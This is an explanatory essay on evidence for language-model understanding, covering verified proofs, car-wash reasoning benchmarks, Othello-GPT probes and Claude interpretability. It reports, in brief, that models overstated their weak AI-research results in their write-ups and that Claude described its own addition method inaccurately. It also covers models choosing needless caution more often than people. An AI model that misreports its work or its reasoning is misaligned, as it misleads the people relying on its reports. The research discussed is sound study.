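A checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, so people still have to make sure that the formal theorem is the one they care about. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how auditors did this. They rebuilt the proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify, ran three separate checkers on it, and found no unproved gaps and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. They also expanded the definitions to confirm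 that the theorem concerned Hilbert spaces, since mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class.

To find the proof, the model must have had some way of telling promising ideas from useless ones, which required using the relations between mathematical concepts correctly. Trying every possible sequence of steps until the checker accepted one would take no grasp of mathematics, but with ten options at each of 100 steps, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to try. A machine like Block's couldn't have looked up an answer that nobody had known. Known techniques from the model's training text surely helped, as they help human mathematicians.

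The Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 problem about when polynomial formulas can be reversed, is an even simpler case to check. An AI model found a counterexample in July 2026, and Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that it had been verified by the next morning. The counterexample is a set of formulas, so people can test it by calculation whatever they think of the model that produced it.

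These results are strong evidence of understanding in the sense of correct use, at least within mathematics. They don't settle whether a model's words refer to anything. David Hilbert reportedly said that geometry should work just as well with "tables, chairs and beer mugs" in place of "points, lines and planes". Likewise, a proof about operators would remain valid if we replaced every "operator" with "flurm". Piantadosi and Hill could reply that mathematicians also know operators mainly through their relations to other concepts. Someone who thinks that "sock" needs a connection with real socks can accept this about operators and still hold that view. The proof also isn't evidence of whether the model experienced anything while finding it. A proof checker can verify every line without anyone supposing that the checker has experiences.

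### When the write-up is better than the result

Most work has no proof checker. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a new way of training AI. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human invention that the models had never seen, a technique that lets an AI learn from its own earlier mistakes. The models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement.

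The models' write-ups made these results look much better than they were, as the article's subtitle suggests ("Not yet, but it will claim otherwise"). The models may have misjudged their own experiments or imitated published papers, which nearly always report a success. Human researchers exaggerate too, so the exaggeration doesn't show that the models failed to understand the research. But the write-ups do show that a competent-sounding account of an experiment is poor evidence that the experiment worked.

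The 15% is weak evidence against understanding as well, because most people who understand how AI training works have never invented an important new method. It is more useful as a reason not to infer too much from the proofs. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most tests of AI's research ability use tasks where success is easy to verify, though in much of research it isn't. A model that does well when a checker can reject its mistakes may do worse when it has to find them itself.

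### The car wash

In February 2026 a much easier question spread on social media: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? They should drive, because the car has to be there. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) put the question to each model ten times. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, always recommended driving, and 33 never did. GPT-5 was right seven times. Of 10,000 people who had to choose between the same two answers, 71.5% chose driving.

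A right answer to this question can have nothing to do with the car. Perplexity's model Sonar once recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. A model might also simply favour driving. To detect this, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small change removes the hidden requirement. For instance, replacing a couch with a lamp reverses the choice that people prefer, because a person can carry a lamp. They calculated

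S = P(cautious choice when required) − P(cautious choice when not required)

The "cautious choice" is the one that satisfies the requirement, such as driving to the car wash. A model that always chooses driving gets full marks when driving is necessary, but its S is 0.

| | Cautious when required | Cautious when not required | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
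| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Most of these models adjusted their answers to the requirement most of the time, which a fixed preference can't explain. But all of them were needlessly cautious more often than people were. The comparison somewhat favours people, because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which their human raters largely agreed. Questions like the original one, where something has to be at the destination, were still the hardest. When asked about going across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model chose driving only 46% of the time.

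Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash for seven models whose probabilities they could read. Distance should make no difference to someone who has to bring the car, but every model became more inclined to drive as the distance grew. Six favoured walking at short range and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance, though mainly because it had little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. The need for the car influenced these models' answers but did not fully determine them.

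### Competence and performance

More than a quarter of the people in Wunderlich's survey chose walking, yet nobody would conclude that they don't know how car washes work. They had two buttons to press and probably didn't think for long. Linguists similarly assume that a speaker who says "the keys to the cabinet is on the table" knows English grammar (competence) but has made a slip in using it (performance). Mancoridis and colleagues' framework leaves little room for such slips, because a single wrong answer makes f differ from f\*.

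Mistakes by people and models can both be excused as slips, but only if there is some sign of the underlying competence. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) looked for that competence with 1,145 questions that hide an impossibility among distracting numbers, such as using a lighter 50 metres under water. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined the task only 54.8% of the time. GLM-5.1 identified the impossibility but went ahead anyway on 44% of the questions. When the researchers later asked about the relevant fact without the task, models that had gone ahead could often supply it. Wu and colleagues call this a failure of "elicitation, not competence". They had deliberately kept questions that a strong model got wrong, so the failure rates don't describe everyday use.

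The wording around a question can make the same difference. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all 100 attempts after a short prompt that structured its reasoning. When the researchers put that prompt inside two longer sets of instructions, the model was right in 0 of 20 attempts with one set and 6 of 20 with the other. Only two of those six answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so it had the relevant knowledge even when it gave the wrong answer.

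Whether this excuses the wrong answers depends on what the competence is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had it if it only means knowing that a car must be at the car wash. But if it includes recognizing, without help, that this fact decides the question, a model that fails ten times out of ten lacks it. Someone who can recite the principles of chess but never applies them in a game is a weak player. Understanding in the sense of correct use seems to require the second kind of competence, so an occasional lapse is excusable but consistent failure counts against a model.

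A model's mistake isn't stronger evidence against understanding just because a person wouldn't make it. People misjudge the lengths of lines in optical illusions, a mistake that measuring with a ruler would avoid, and this doesn't show that they fail to understand length. But odd mistakes do make a model's abilities harder to predict. A mathematician who can settle a famous problem will almost certainly see why a car has to be at a car wash, because people with the first ability almost always have the second. Nobody has established that these abilities go together in language models, so we can't use a model's proof as evidence that it can plan an errand, or its bad advice about an errand as evidence against the proof.

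## Evidence from inside the models

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model ran two processes in parallel. One estimated the total at about 92, and the other used a stored fact, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, to get the last digit. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method most people learn at school.

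Carrying the 1 would also have given 95, and so would memorising the sum. Researchers can't tell from an answer which process produced it, and the model's own explanation may be wrong, so they look inside the model. Claude's explanation probably imitated how people describe addition.

### Probes and interventions

A model processes a prompt in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations change with the prompt, while the model's parameters stay the same.

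A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some fact off the activations. For example, they might record the activations for thousands of sentences, label each sentence by whether it mentions food, and fit a formula that predicts the label. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here the x's are the activations, the w's are weights the probe learns, and b is a constant. A positive score means the sentence mentions food. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations must contain information about food.

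The model may not use that information, though. A passer-by can tell from a warm bonnet that somebody has driven a car recently, but the car doesn't use the warmth, and heating the bonnet with a hairdryer wouldn't change how it drives. Researchers can run a similar test on a model, called an intervention, by changing some of its activations and checking whether its output changes as expected. Interventions can also mislead, because a large change may have effects that never occur when the model runs normally.

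### Learning Othello from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used both methods on a small model trained on games of Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The model, Othello-GPT, worked like a language model, but its whole vocabulary was the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. It learned to predict the next move from games written only as lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5". Nobody gave it the rules or any information about the board.

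The researchers trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks, which are more flexible. The table shows the lowest error rates across the layers.

| Training | Top prediction was illegal | Squares wrong, linear probe | Squares wrong, flexible probe |
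|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random legal games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Guessing that every square is empty would be wrong 47% of the time. Probes on the untrained network were wrong only about 25% of the time, because its activations preserve some information about the moves even though it has learned nothing. After training, the error rate fell to 1.7%. That drop, rather than the low final figure alone, is the evidence that training produced a record of the board.

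Memorising games can't explain the results. The researchers trained another version without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. When they tested it on games that did open with C5, only 0.02% of its top predictions were illegal.

To test whether Othello-GPT used its record of the board, the researchers changed its activations until the probe indicated a different position, such as one with a black disc on E6 instead of a white one. Later layers partly undid the change, so the researchers repeated it at each of those layers. They then compared the legal moves in the altered position with the same number of the model's most probable moves, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. The model averaged 0.12 errors, whereas its original predictions would have averaged 2.68. The method worked just as well on positions that no legal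 game could reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59.

This is far stronger evidence than the probe results, because a program that had learned only which moves tend to follow one another would have no basis for choosing the right moves in an impossible position.

Only the flexible probe read the board well, and because such a probe can do some calculation of its own, it might have worked out part of the board from information about the moves. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt by labelling discs "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black and white. Linear probes then read more than 99% of squares correctly from the fourth layer onwards. The earlier linear probes had failed because black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next,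 so no single set of weights could pick it out. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found similar board features in seven language models trained on the game.

### Many small rules

Later work suggests that Othello-GPT updates its board with many local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that an earlier group had found in a single neuron, one of the model's basic computing units. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule can be wrong because it doesn't take the colour of the discs into account, and other neurons then have to correct it.

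Singh and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the position. In one layer, this explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They then switched off the neurons that responded to a particular pattern, such as a diagonal line that makes a move legal. For squares away from the centre, the probability the model gave that move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases. When a different pattern made the move legal, the probability fell that far in only 8% of cases. These neurons clearly matter, but in most cases the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability without them, so the model must also have other ways of finding legal moves.

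A model can use these local rules and still represent the board, though critics sometimes treat the two as alternatives. Even hundreds of special-case rules can amount to a representation if their results all go into one record that the model's later decisions depend on. The interventions are good evidence that Othello-GPT has something like this record. The local rules are evidence against a different claim, that the model discovered the short general rule about trapped discs that people learn in a minute.

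If the record is coherent, the model should treat the same moves as legal after any two openings that lead to the same position. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found that a model trained on random games usually passed this test, while one trained on real games failed it for most pairs of openings. The second model soon began making illegal moves when the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. Expert players avoid most bad positions, so their games contain few unusual ones for a model to learn from. The model may also have been trained on too few games. Either way, a model can predict well on familiar material without a consistent picture of the underlying situation.

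Even the model trained on random games seems to rely on its board less towards the end of a game, when few squares are left and simpler shortcuts may be enough. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability it gave to illegal moves rose to 7.1% by the 58th move. They also trained probes that could tell legal moves from illegal ones, and illegal moves onto occupied squares from illegal moves that trap nothing. But they left interventions to future work, so their probes show that the activations contain this information, not that the model uses it.

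### Features shared across languages

Othello has a fixed board and a few exact rules, so success there doesn't guarantee that a language model can represent the much messier world that people write about. Language models are also harder to examine. A single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things, apparently because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Lindsey and colleagues therefore studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by building a replacement model that approximated its calculations with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it". The researchers traced how features affected one another in the replacement, then checked their conclusions by intervening on Claude itself.

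For example, Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the connection between the two cities, but the researchers found active features for Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. When they replaced the activity of these features with that of the California features, Claude answered "Sacramento". This shows that Claude used Texas as an intermediate step, although it also had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

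They also asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. When they suppressed the features for opposites and activated synonym features taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym of "small" in the right language each time. The three prompts have almost no words in common, so a process that worked only with sequences of words in one language couldn't easily explain this.

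The sharing was incomplete. Only 10 of the 27 features had much influence on the answer in all three languages, and English seemed to be the default. The researchers also had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal strength, so the experiment shows that these features can control the answer, but it is less clear how much they normally do.

### The "can't answer" circuit

Lindsey and colleagues also studied what determines whether Claude answers a question. When they used it as a base model and gave it "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to complete, it wrote "Pickleball". Batkin isn't a known athlete, but a sentence like this usually ends with the name of a sport. As an assistant, Claude instead apologised and wrote that it had no record of him.

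The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which are apparently active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features. A familiar name such as "Michael Jordan" activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features and allow Claude to answer "Basketball".

Interventions supported most of this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, Claude named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features for Michael Jordan, Claude sometimes replied with a word such as "Underspecified".

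This circuit can misfire when Claude recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated some of the "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" signal, and Claude then guessed a plausible paper from his field. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. It had declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

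Something similar might happen with nonsense questions. The "can't answer" features are also active when Claude corrects or questions a user's premise, so they may contribute to pushback. If familiar topics suppress these features, a model could answer a question about what fried eggs eat for breakfast, because fried eggs and breakfast are both familiar even though the combination makes no sense. It should object more readily to "How many flurms are in a dask?", because the words are unfamiliar. This would also help explain why ordinary professional vocabulary makes the questions in BullshitBench so effective.

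But these experiments were about people's names, so this explanation of how models respond to nonsense is only a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by measuring the "can't answer" features while a model answers absurd questions and similarly worded sensible ones. If the features were inactive for both, the model would probably have missed the absurdity. If they were active for the absurd questions but too weak to affect the reply, the model would have detected something wrong and answered anyway.

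The circuit may not work the same way in every model, since changing a similar signal had little effect on the models in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. Even in Claude, activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make it refuse the question about Michael Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be very strong. Lindsey and colleagues say the circuit they found is only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present the successes, so their examples show what can happen inside Claude but not how often it happens.

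### Whether models organise sentences alike

If separately trained models organise language in the same way, they may all have learned something about meaning. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, measured how similarly 16 models represent sentences. In each model, they took one list of activations per sentence and calculated the distance between every pair of sentences. Two models are similar in this sense if, for example, both place "The dog barked" closer to "The puppy growled" than to "Taxes rose". They then ranked the distances in each model and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A score of 1 means two models order the distances identically, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

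They did this for 750 natural sentences and then for altered versions of them, including Jabberwocky sentences, which keep the grammar but replace the content words. The examples in the table are only illustrations.

| Material | Illustration | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Natural sentence | The farmer fed the hungry goat | Highest |
| One content word invented | The farmer fed the hungry goam | About 0.48 |
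| List of real words | goat fed farmer hungry | 0.38 |
| Jabberwocky sentence | The varmel feb the hunbry goam | 0.34 |
| List of invented words | goam feb varmel hunbry | 0.31 |

Both familiar words and sentence structure increased agreement, but the lists of invented words, which have neither, still scored about two-thirds as high as sentences with a single invented word. The models can hardly have agreed about what "goam feb varmel hunbry" means. They may have responded similarly to spelling, the length of the list or the way software cuts unfamiliar words into tokens. The invented words may also have kept some trace of meaning, because the researchers' software made them resemble the originals. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they share an understanding of a text, unless researchers compare it with agreement on material that means nothing.

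Wu and Khosla also made more informative comparisons, in which they gave one model the original sentences and the other a changed version. Agreement fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 for paraphrases, but to 0.22 when they scrambled the words. Scrambling keeps every word, yet it lowered agreement far more than paraphrasing, which changes many words but keeps the meaning. The models must therefore share more than a response to vocabulary. Agreement also fell from 0.43 to 0.18 when "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" became "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel".

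Yet it barely changed when "The president advised the doctor" became "The doctor advised the president". Wu and Khosla averaged the activations over all the tokens in a sentence, which may blur information about who did what to whom, so this result doesn't show that the models confuse the two. The models' arrangements of the sentences were also much less alike in which sentences were closest to each other (a score of about 0.10) than in their broad layout (about 0.53). Two models might both group medical sentences together, for example, but differ in which of them is nearest to a given sentence. The sentences were all in English, and the 16 models were all open ones with no more than about 7 billion parameters, so the largest chatbots may differ.

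### Degrees of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use findings like these to argue that understanding comes in several grades. They assume that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and they look for mechanisms that make such connections.

The most basic level is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. An earlier Claude model had a feature that responded to text naming or describing the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, and to pictures of it. When researchers set this feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The feature therefore affected what Claude wrote and wasn't merely correlated with the subject.

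The next grade, understanding the state of the world, means connecting concepts into facts, such as the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco. Beckmann and Queloz also include tracking changes, as Othello-GPT does when discs change colour.

The highest grade is principled understanding, where a model replaces many separate facts with a rule that explains them. Their main example is a tiny model that another team trained to add numbers "modulo 113", which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. On that clock, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 past a full turn. At first the model memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

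The researchers found that the model had learned to treat each number as an angle. It combined the angles of two numbers, a and b, with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

It then gave each possible answer c a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Here k is the number of turns the angle makes as a number goes from 0 to 113. For 55 + 71, the right answer, 13, scores 1 for every k. With k = 1, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, almost as high. With k = 40, 14 scores only −0.61, but another wrong answer, 30, scores 0.99. The model separated the right answer from the wrong ones by adding up the scores for five values of k, since only the right answer scored high on all of them.

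This is a convincing case of a model finding a general method. But the model only did addition, and its training penalised large parameters, which pushed it towards a compact solution. Claude's method for 36 + 59 is less tidy. Beckmann and Queloz accept this, and describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, from memorised phrases and crude shortcuts to general procedures. Even when a model has a good mechanism, a worse one may override it. Some models have a circuit that correctly follows the logic of an argument, but other mechanisms respond to the argument's content. These models are therefore less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, such as that all vegetations are institutions.

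This account fits the uneven results of experiments on chatbots better than a simple yes or no. It explains how a model could solve a hard problem and then give bad advice about a car wash. But it could also explain any other result, since a supporter can attribute each success to a good mechanism and each failure to a bad one. Researchers can test the account only when they identify the mechanism behind a particular answer, which they can do for only some prompts.

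### Structure without reference

A sceptic can accept that all these mechanisms exist and still deny that they are about anything. A system that predicts text about a bridge needs some internal state that correlates with mentions of the bridge, but that state need not refer to the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz consider a comparison with climate models. An expert can find jet streams in a climate model's calculations even if none of its variables stands for one, but nobody would say the model understands jet streams.

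They reply that Othello-GPT is different because linear probes can read its board easily, the arrangement of its features resembles the real board, and changing its record of the board changes its moves. The last point is the strongest, while the resemblance is weaker evidence because Li and colleagues found a jumbled version of the grid even in an untrained network. Together, these points make a good case that Othello-GPT has a usable record of the game, whereas the climate model may not have a usable record of jet streams.

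These results don't settle what the record refers to. Suppose someone invented a game about 64 villages that change allegiance under exactly the same rules as Othello, and wrote down its moves with the same 60 labels. The lists of moves would be identical, so training on them would produce the same model, with the same features and responses to every intervention. Nothing inside it would show whether the record was about discs or villages. The same problem arises for a language model's features, although a rival interpretation of ordinary language would have to fit far more connections.

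Anyone who thinks the model's record is about discs therefore has to point to something outside the model, such as where the lists came from. Beckmann and Queloz partly do this when they draw on Mollo and Millière's view that a state can represent something because training selected it for that purpose. Researchers can't confirm that training did this by examining only the finished model. But they can test whether a "sock" feature makes a chatbot warn people against eating socks without first settling what the feature refers to.
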